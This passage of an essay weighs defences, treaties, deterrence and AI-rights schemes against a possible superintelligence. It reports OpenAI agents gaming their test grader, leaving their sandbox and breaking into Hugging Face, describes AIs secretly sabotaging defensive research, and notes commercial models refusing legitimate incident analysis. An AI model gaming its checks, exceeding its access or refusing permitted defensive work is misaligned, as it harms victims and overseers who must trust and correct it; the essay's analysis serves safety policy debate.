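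None of this would give humans a clear victory, but Buterin doesn't think they need one. An AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail could deter it from attacking. This is a useful reply to Lopez, who thinks a plan that doesn't win has no value. But deterrence works only on an AI that can wait and would lose something by failing. An AI that expected its owners to retrain it next week might attack even with a low chance of success.

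Buterin's defences must also be outside the AI's control. He lists three conditions: the AI must not already control the local authorities that provide physical security, it must not be able to hack every country's defences at once, and it must not dominate public debate so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He says defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes the worst case as a sudden leap that lets whoever makes it get every other improvement before anyone else can respond. So he still wants to slow superintelligence down, and would rather it came in thirty years than in ten, or in ten than in three.

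Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies on LessWrong that nobody in the scenario's bad ending ever learns to make an AI loyal to anyone. In the same discussion, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argues more generally that by that stage AIs would be designing all the defensive technology, and the best AIs would be on the same side. If a filter or sensor threatened their plan, they could fail to invent it or produce a bad version.

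Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, thinks people might catch an AI sabotaging defensive work. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences and have human experts write their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo expects the AI to fund plenty of impressive projects and neglect the few that would stop it, and he doubts that people would agree on what the omission meant. He compares it to OpenAI's failure to pioneer better corporate governance, which some people find suspicious and others find normal. His reply seems right about an organisation whose leaders already trust the AI, but the test could work if they don't.

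Kokotajlo concedes that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, including a disease, if a trustworthy AI and its company put the countermeasures in place. But he doubts that a trustworthy AI will be close enough behind the leader, and thinks a six-month lead is probably too much to overcome. Davidson disagrees, because installing physical equipment everywhere takes years, and so does a takeover. Neither treats the AI as unbeatable by definition, and they disagree about lead times and trust, which people can influence.

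Yudkowsky doubts that defensive AI will keep up with destructive AI. If it will, he asks, why had nobody already built an AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by AI? He adds that even Covid-19 didn't lead to heavy investment in preventing the next disaster. These examples are evidence that people neglect defence, and the remedy for that is to put more effort into it.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in?

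The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a rare test of defences against real AIs that nobody had told to attack, though the agents were far from superintelligent. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They were mostly trying to learn how the program marking their test worked so that they could fool it.

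People had chances to stop the agents much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that reached OpenAI's staff in May and June. Months later, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that the agents had been probing Hugging Face since 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that he told Reuters catching them then could have prevented the much bigger attack in July. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to announce the break-in, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

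| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents probe Hugging Face from two hijacked accounts | Apparently nobody | The Straits Times |
| Late May | Agents exchange messages on an improvised board and reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI | Axios |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the agents | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue | Axios |
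| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak | Hugging Face, by 16 July at the latest | Forlini, Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Agents get into some of OpenAI's own systems, and a monitoring tool raises an alert | OpenAI | Axios, Forlini |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI | Forlini |

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were responsible. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. According to Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, Hugging Face had already contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI by the time OpenAI noticed.

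Hugging Face did better. It uses language models to separate real threats from the noise in its security data, and they helped to expose the intrusion. The company closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and found no sign that anyone had tampered with the AI models it offers to the public. The defence was far from perfect, since the agents had run their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

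Hugging Face also ran into an unexpected problem. It wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, but the leading commercial models refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face instead ran a freely available Chinese model on its own computers, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. It now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. Simple lessons like this are a good argument for practising against weaker AIs, since they take little effort to apply and are hard to think of in advance.

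All this counts against the idea that defence is wasted. The agents failed at most of what they tried and left evidence for weeks, and the worst delays came from human decisions and inadequate monitoring. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. (Hindsight makes them look clearer than they were, since a company that stopped a test after every odd alert would stop many harmless ones.)

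But the case is less reassuring about stronger AIs. These agents weren't trying to destroy anything, and ran the destructive commands only as simulations. More skilled agents might also have succeeded in hiding what they did. The company with the best view of the agents was the slowest to understand what was happening. A misaligned superintelligence would probably begin inside a company like OpenAI, so that company's monitoring would matter more than Hugging Face's.

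### The doomed rock climber

Hunt argues that safety work is harmful as well as useless. If every solution leaks, he says, research and industry standards merely enable reckless development, because people assume that somebody will find a proper solution in time. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne turn this suspicion into an argument with explicit premises. They present it as a puzzle in which plausible steps lead to a conclusion that hardly anyone will like.

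Imagine watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but it won't prevent the fall. Without it she may break some bones, and with it she may die, so you shouldn't give it to her. The version about AI has four premises:

1. An AI is certain to fail at some point, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
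2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we expect AI to have reached at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that we shouldn't provide AI safety measures, but their argument doesn't apply to every precaution. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or locking front doors, because a sterile scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time and locking a door doesn't make burglars more powerful.

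Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends somewhere on fallible people or devices, and that near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, while random destruction requires very little. Even if safety and danger stayed level on average, danger would sometimes get ahead. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor growing stronger together, where Luthor needs to succeed only once and does more damage the later he succeeds.

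A second reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is that the first failure isn't the only one that matters. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it is right, even though the first successful attack will then be fifteen times as deadly. Another holist argument is that people learn from accidents. Cappelen and colleagues respond, using a climbing analogy, that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. They also doubt that organisations can learn fast enough to keep up with AI.

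I find the holists more convincing because, while a climber who falls goes back to the ground, an AI company that has an accident keeps its chips, its methods and usually its models, and can carry on from where it was. Without safety measures, the world may suffer the small accident and then the large one. An early failure makes a later one less likely only if it persuades people to stop or teaches them to do better, and this is the kind of learning that Cappelen and colleagues doubt. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down the prototype that had led it, delayed its Astra model and improved its monitoring. But it did not stop building more powerful models, and the smaller warnings in May and June had taught it very little.

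The reply closest to defence is mitigation, which means accepting that the climber will fall and putting a net under her. Cappelen and colleagues grant that ordinary mitigation can be valuable, such as developing an antiviral for someone whom an AI is about to infect. They doubt that it would prevent a final catastrophe, partly because undoing damage is harder than causing it. It might also change when failures happen. Suppose that the damage grows with the square of the number of years before the first failure. A failure in year five does 25 units of damage. If mitigation makes years two and eight equally likely instead, the average date stays the same, but the expected damage rises to

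(2² + 8²) ÷ 2 = 34.

The mathematics is correct, but Cappelen and colleagues don't show that mitigation would spread out the dates like this. The argument also ignores that mitigation is meant to reduce the damage in every year. In the example, a net would outweigh the effect of the spread if it removed more than about a quarter of the damage. Cappelen and colleagues also describe handles that the climber could use on the way up and grab as she fell. With these, she might fall from higher up and still be better off.

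This argument is most useful for sorting defences by whether they also encourage people to build or use more powerful AI. Air filters and vaccine factories mostly don't; they protect people without helping anyone build a stronger AI. Monitoring inside an AI company offers some protection, but managers who trust their monitors will probably let more powerful agents do more. Monitoring can still be worth having, but a company that installs it should decide beforehand what it won't do with the extra confidence.

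### Dividing a budget

Invented numbers can show how all this affects a choice between defence and prevention. Suppose that a government expects a hostile AI and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of being weak, a 30 per cent chance of being strong and a 20 per cent chance of being unbeatable. One more unit of spending on defence raises humanity's chance of survival by four percentage points against a weak AI, two against a strong one and none against an unbeatable one. The overall gain is

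0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.6 points.

Prevention works by making an unbeatable AI less likely. Suppose that humanity survives a weak AI 90 per cent of the time and never survives an unbeatable one. If a unit of prevention moves x points of probability from the unbeatable case to the weak one, it adds 0.9x points of survival. It is the better choice only if

0.9x > 2.6, or x > 2.9.

The 20 per cent chance that nothing will work lowers the value of defence but leaves it far from worthless. If the chances were 25, 15 and 60 per cent, a unit of defence would still add 1.3 points, and prevention would have to move more than 1.4 points to beat it. Lopez's verdict follows only if the chance of an unbeatable AI is 100 per cent.

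Defence might also make people complacent, so that they build more dangerous AI. The same figure implies that a unit of defence would do more harm than good if this complacency moved more than about 2.9 percentage points of probability from the weak case to the unbeatable one. A measure that mainly reassured investors might do that, but an air filter seems unlikely to.

Defence and prevention also make each other more valuable. If prevention has already shifted ten points of probability from an unbeatable AI to a weak one, the next unit of defence adds 3.0 points to the overall chance of survival instead of 2.6, because the AI is more likely to be one that defence can stop. If defence has raised survival against a weak AI from 90 to 94 per cent, each point that prevention shifts adds 0.94 points instead of 0.9. But survival cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the third unit of defence could add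 only two points against a weak AI, and a government that had already spent heavily on defence would have more reason to pay for prevention.

A real government would have trouble estimating any of these numbers. The hardest might be x, because it depends on whether anyone can get rival companies and countries to slow down.

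## Can development be stopped or slowed before a superintelligence exists?

If nothing can stop a finished superintelligence, people have to act before anyone finishes one. Campaigners for a ban now argue this openly. In June 2026, Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* demanded a worldwide prohibition because "there is no technical solution in sight" for controlling AIs vastly smarter than humans. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, thinks that slowing development down would do nothing about the danger. (He runs ControlAI, a non-profit that has shown a draft ban to congressional offices in Washington.)

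Unlike Lopez, both start from what engineers can't do today, so their argument supports a ban that ends once somebody learns how to build a superintelligence safely. The best-known demand for a ban, the Statement on Superintelligence, takes this form. The statement, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff among the other signatories. Stuart Russell also signed, but described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense".

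The statement is thirty words long, so it leaves out who would judge whether scientists agree, and how they could agree about a machine nobody has built.

### The case for a halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a superintelligence would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods and knowledge like today's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at MIRI, sets out what a halt would involve. The researchers don't expect developers to solve alignment in time. Nobody can give a model a chosen goal by adjusting the numbers inside it by hand. Developers also keep failing at easier tasks, such as stopping users from persuading a model to break its rules.

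Scher and colleagues' case doesn't depend on extinction being certain. They observe that many experts put the chance at around 10 per cent, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Their case could hold even if defences partly worked. If defences halved a 10 per cent risk, the remaining 5 per cent would still amount to 400 million expected deaths.

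Scher and colleagues reject defence as a substitute for a halt. Some new technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may be cheap to use and hopelessly difficult to defend against. Even where defence wins in the end, attackers may have the advantage at first. AI might one day secure every critical computer system, for instance, but there will probably be a period before then when it can break into them. A superintelligence could also invent kinds of weapon that nobody has thought of. Scher and colleagues therefore find it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

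This is a better argument than N+1 because it works even if most defences succeed. Suppose that AI leads to twenty dangerous technologies and defenders have a 90 per cent chance of coping with each. Their chance of coping with all twenty is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent.

The sum assumes that the twenty are independent, but many wouldn't be. Buterin's air filters, for example, would work against a whole family of engineered diseases. Also, a technology that nobody can defend against is fatal only if somebody hostile gets it and uses it.

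### A treaty with numbers in it

Under the MIRI proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition and recruit as many other countries as possible. Both have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped without making anyone else stop, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

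Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Anyone planning to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and supervision, while smaller training runs would be unrestricted. These limits are severe. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so training either again would be illegal. People could still use existing models.

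Inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

The chip limit fits the upper training limit fairly well. If each chip manages 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 of them would need

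10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years, to reach it. They would pass the lower limit in a week, however, so someone with a small unregistered cluster could easily do work that legally requires approval.

The treaty would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but consider it necessary, because developers can improve AI with more computing power or better methods, and blocking only one would leave the other open. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough for governments to interview them and protect those who report violations. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions, then other means of disruption, which Scher and colleagues leave vague.

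Scher and colleagues give some idea of what would end the halt, which the Statement on Superintelligence doesn't. Alignment researchers would need a multi-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts would have to agree that their methods work. They say this may take decades. In November 2025, they thought their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that delay would weaken it. They also admitted that governments didn't want it.

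### Will someone always build it?

Lopez, writing as pataphor, insists that a shutdown will never happen because someone will always see an advantage in building more powerful agentic AI. If the United States, China and Russia sign an agreement, he thinks they will almost certainly go on building in secret. If they keep their word, North Korea or Canada may build it, or failing that a terrorist group, a lone madman or a brilliant teenager with a quantum computer. Even if nobody succeeds within ten years, he expects someone to do so in 25 or 50.

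The poorest builders on the list, such as a teenager in a basement, can't yet train a leading model. Training one requires thousands of specialised chips from a supply chain with very few manufacturers, a great deal of electricity and a large building. Lopez acknowledges the hardware barrier in another comment, where he is glad that AI takes "Big, expensive hardware". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily.

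Governments, at the top of the list, are harder to dismiss because they can pay for a secret site, guard it and punish employees who talk about it. Scher and colleagues name secret projects in member countries, and countries that don't join the treaty, as two of the main threats to their plan, and say it is hard to predict how well inspections would stop them.

Lopez's objection also gets stronger with time. On past trends, the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year, so an AI that is far too big to train legally today would eventually fit under the treaty's limits. The table shows how many years that would take at the past rate, and at an invented rate of 1.5 times a year if the ban on research slowed progress.

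| Operations needed to train the AI today | Years until it needs under 10²⁴ (3× a year) | Years until it needs under 10²² (3× a year) | Years until it needs under 10²⁴ (1.5× a year) | Years until it needs under 10²² (1.5× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 4 | 8 | 11 | 23 |
| 10²⁸ | 8 | 13 | 23 | 34 |
| 10³⁰ | 13 | 17 | 34 | 45 |

The bottom row uses the figure Karnofsky assumed for an AI able to do any remote worker's job. Once training such an AI took only 10²² operations, a terrorist group with $500,000 could do it secretly in a week. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong and may be impossible.

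Nobody knows which rate to expect. The past rate comes from an industry that could spend freely on experiments, so progress under a treaty would probably be slower. A single discovery could also invalidate the whole table. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

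Lopez is probably right that a halt can't last for ever, particularly one that only controls chips. But he treats a halt that fails after 25 years as if it were no halt. Twenty-five years is the kind of delay that MIRI is asking for, and it would be very valuable if researchers used it to learn how to build a superintelligence that doesn't want to fight. Lopez's own favourite plan is for Bengio to build a non-agentic AI and for governments then to outlaw today's kinds of AI. That is also a worldwide ban, and North Korea could ignore it just as easily.

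Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent. Continuations, a blog, answers doubts about verifying a US–Chinese slowdown by noting that the United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other either, yet built an inspection system that has held for more than fifty years. This shows that rivals can check up on each other, but India, Pakistan and North Korea still tested nuclear weapons during those years. The world has survived the spread of nuclear weapons to a few more countries. An AI treaty would have to work better than the nuclear one for as long as it lasted, because if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the world would not survive even one superintelligence.

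### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* together. They doubt that countries would keep a promise to stop. Armed forces want the very abilities that a moratorium would forbid, and without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. (This is a good objection to a voluntary pause. It has less force against MIRI's treaty, which has inspectors and ends in coercion.)

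Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to threaten each other's projects instead. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government that feared a rival's project would begin by spying on it. It could then sabotage the project secretly, by bribing or blackmailing an employee to tamper with the training data, or by hacking the software so that the finished AI performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's cooling system or power supply, first through computer networks and then with missiles. Finally, it could threaten things unrelated to AI.

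Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation exists by default and needs no treaty. A rival's superintelligence would endanger a country whether or not the rival kept control of it, so the country has a reason to disable the rival's project. Protecting the project would be very difficult. Burying a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

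A country that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that has just been attacked can still fire its surviving missiles. A country facing a rival with a decisive strategic advantage may have no way to retaliate, so its threat to do so would be empty. Hendrycks and colleagues rely here on something close to the Zeus Paradox, but they apply it only to the finished AI. An unfinished AI still depends on a building full of fragile machines that a saboteur can damage.

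This timing causes most of the problems. Nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that everyone has seen, whereas a government practising MAIM has to attack a rival that hasn't attacked anyone, based on what its spies believe the rival's computers contain. If it acts too soon, it wrecks an ordinary business, but by the time it has proof, it may be too late. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are answering customers' questions or running ten thousand AI researchers. OpenAI needed a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a foreign spy agency would usually know less than the company does. There may also be little time to find out, since the last three doublings take 27 days in the fastest takeoff described above.

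Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing the uncertainty by letting rivals inspect each other. An AI could examine a data centre's code and report only whether the owner was training a forbidden kind of model, so that no human inspector learned any secrets. They concede that this is speculative. They are more confident about spying, and think an undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to get inside most AI companies.

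Escalation is the other danger, since the countries most likely to threaten each other have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to publish their steps of escalation in advance, build data centres far from cities, and get better at cyberattacks so that they never need missiles. But attacks that are hard to detect are poor deterrents. As they note, training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which gives a saboteur cover. A victim who mistakes sabotage for a software bug won't be deterred and will simply start again. It may also mistake a real bug for sabotage and retaliate. Corrupting the training data could leave the rival with a working AI that is more badly misaligned than before.

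The historical evidence for MAIM is mixed. Israel and the United States are widely believed to have used the Stuxnet worm to damage Iran's nuclear equipment, which delayed Iran's programme but didn't end it. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Governments sometimes let a rival acquire a dangerous weapon because trying to stop it seems worse.

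MAIM would therefore be dangerous to depend on, but fear of sabotage could still be useful. A government that expects an attack on its data centres has a reason to let inspectors in and prove that the centres are harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and see it partly as a way to get such openness. Miotti likewise wants a ban backed by deterrence.

### Slowing down without stopping

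By September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for something milder, under the slogan "pacing the frontier", which is also the name of an open letter. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, linked to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that made the idea famous. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, with no worse motives, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

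Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that the evaluators can check whether the company keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei says that pacing development doesn't mean halting it.

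In 2023, Amodei saw no point in a pause because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants more time because AIs are now dangerous enough to learn from but still weak enough for humans to survive, so his argument assumes that preparation can help rather than that it is futile.

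Miotti's claim that slowing down does nothing must therefore assume that researchers would waste the time. Suppose that in each year before superintelligence they have a 15 per cent chance of learning how to make it safe. Over five years, they succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56 per cent,

and two more years raise this to 68 per cent. If the yearly chance is only 1 per cent, the same two years take them from 5 per cent to 7. Miotti would be nearly right in that case, but then a ban would have to last for generations to do much good.

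Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needs to control the pace of frontier development and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk backed the idea, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about takeoff, which depends on the AI a company uses internally to build the next one.

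In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company was leading the race and preparing to go public. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that slow its competitors.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, allow independent tests, and admit evaluators. The government could block a model if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. The most specific proposal would slow development by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help train later ones, according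 to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

A fixed wait makes more difference the faster AI improves. If a 90-day wait preceded every doubling in the fastest takeoff above, the last three would take

27 + 3 × 90 = 297 days

instead of 27. Defenders would have most of a year in which to notice that something was wrong. The 14-day wait that Anthropic itself plans to try, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), would stretch the 27 days to only 69.

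The calculation assumes that every doubling needs a new model and that the law recognises that model as new. A company could keep improving an old model with small updates and better software tools. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objects more broadly in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A 90-day wait would at least limit the acceleration, if companies couldn't get around it.

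Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time. Nobody knows how to tell reliably what a model might do in future, so they fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. This is a serious problem for the tests in Amodei's plan, but less of a problem for the waiting period, which applies whatever the tests find.

### What if superintelligence isn't coming?

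Some critics reject the whole discussion. Common Dreams reports that the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in November that "There is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger is the "technofascists" who control the software. Present-day AI can already help a government watch its citizens, manipulate opinion and automate warfare.

If she is right, we would lose almost nothing by banning superintelligence alone, because nobody can make one. But such a ban would be hard to enforce. Officials would have to recognise a superintelligence before anyone had finished it, and Westover and Sheffield's doubts about testing apply here too. That is why MIRI proposes limiting computation, which inspectors can measure. However, these limits would immediately stop companies from training even models no better than last year's, whether or not superintelligence was near.

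A treaty would also give governments more of the power that Prescod-Weinstein fears, since they would monitor computers and track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. That argument won't persuade anyone who thinks such a machine is impossible.

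Others think a superintelligence, or something near it, is possible and want it soon because they hope it could cure diseases and end scarcity. Amodei shares some of this hope, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay harms people who would have benefited sooner, and a halt of several decades could harm a great many. Whether a halt would be worth that harm depends on the risk. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million should probably oppose a long halt, but at 10 per cent a long halt is much harder to argue against.

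Amodei's main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He would block sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, partly so that American companies could afford to be careful. This makes some sense, given the estimate that an American pause would use up the lead in about six months. But blocking sales also makes his third step harder, because a government is unlikely to slow down at the request of people who are trying to cut off its chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping dismissed the September essay as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-owned newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI.

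### What had happened by December 2026

No major government had halted or capped the training of advanced AI by the start of December 2026, but the idea had largely entered mainstream politics. In February Lord Hunt, a British peer, called for a moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's researchers don't think anyone can prevent it permanently.

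In September, legislators in Britain and the United States proposed bills to ban superintelligence. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, connects the bills with fears that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control. Alex Sobel's bill in the British Parliament would ban superintelligence at home and commit the country to seeking an international ban. The US bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place. Neither bill had become law by December.

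The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, agreed on much less. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, telling the industry that "whoever wins AI wins". After he met Xi in September, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on the subject. A hotline could prevent the kind of misunderstanding that MAIM makes likely, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

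Trump and six technology companies also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei welcomed it but argues, InfoCom reports, that a single company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public. World leaders called for restraint at the United Nations the same month. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their words on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted practical solutions.

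Calls for a ban grew louder in November. Alexandr Wang, who by then led AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that the next year would have great consequences. He urged the industry to leave its "default path" but didn't say Meta would stop. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, replied that the obvious alternative was to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate with China to make the halt international. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027. Hinton had warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left.

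Companies have slowed down a little. In addition to OpenAI's delays after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It moved dozens of technical staff to that work and planned to move more than a hundred others. That is a small part of the year or two that Amodei wants, and a company that pauses alone mostly gives its rivals time to catch up.

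Anthropic's lobbying also fits badly with Amodei's essays. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Bullock suggests testing Amodei's sincerity by writing the strong bill his essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

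Congress may get the chance to stop or slow AI development. Legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Terry (2026) describes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside his own company.

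The Trump administration has shown that it can halt the use of an AI model without a new law or treaty. Earlier in 2026, as Persuasion recounts, it used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos, and Anthropic had to disable both. But Anthropic had already trained these models, and the controls did not stop it from building the next one.

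## Could rival AIs, legal rights or non-agentic systems keep a superintelligence from forming?

Lopez doesn't expect a ban to hold. He prefers to let people keep building AIs while trying to ensure that no AI has a reason to seize power. Many AIs would have a stake in the same legal and economic order as humans. An AI that broke the rules would risk everything it had earned, and other AIs would resist it because they had something to lose too. Lopez calls this a Madisonian system, after James Madison, who helped design the US constitution so that each branch of government would check the others.

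The argument from N+1 doesn't directly apply to this plan, because the plan has to work only while no AI is strong enough to beat everyone else.

### The rules of the game

In the AI Rights Institute newsletter, Lopez compares the task to designing an online game that people keep playing for years, unlike chess, which ends when somebody wins. Players who always lose will eventually leave or try to wreck the game, so every kind of player needs a fair chance to do well.

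Under Lopez's proposal, an AI would have to work, pay for the servers it runs on and buy insurance against its mistakes. In return it would get the right to keep running, choose its work and own some property. A public ledger would track its reputation, and a good record would bring cheaper insurance and better jobs. Other AIs would earn bounties for catching criminals. Lopez would also make the AI itself legally liable for harm, as in the European Parliament's idea of "electronic persons".

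The hosting bill, which is meant to limit an AI's growth, would do so only if the AI couldn't earn more than the bill. If each copy earned twice its monthly bill and spent the surplus on another copy, one AI would become 4,096 within a year, unless prices fell first. Lopez says copies would push prices down by competing with each other for the same customers.

He also suggests that rewards should build up with calendar time instead of computing cycles, so that an AI that thinks much faster than people wouldn't get rich much faster. This is like paying a salary instead of a fee for each job. The scheme would probably have to be required by law, because customers would rather pay for results and a fast AI would earn more outside the scheme.

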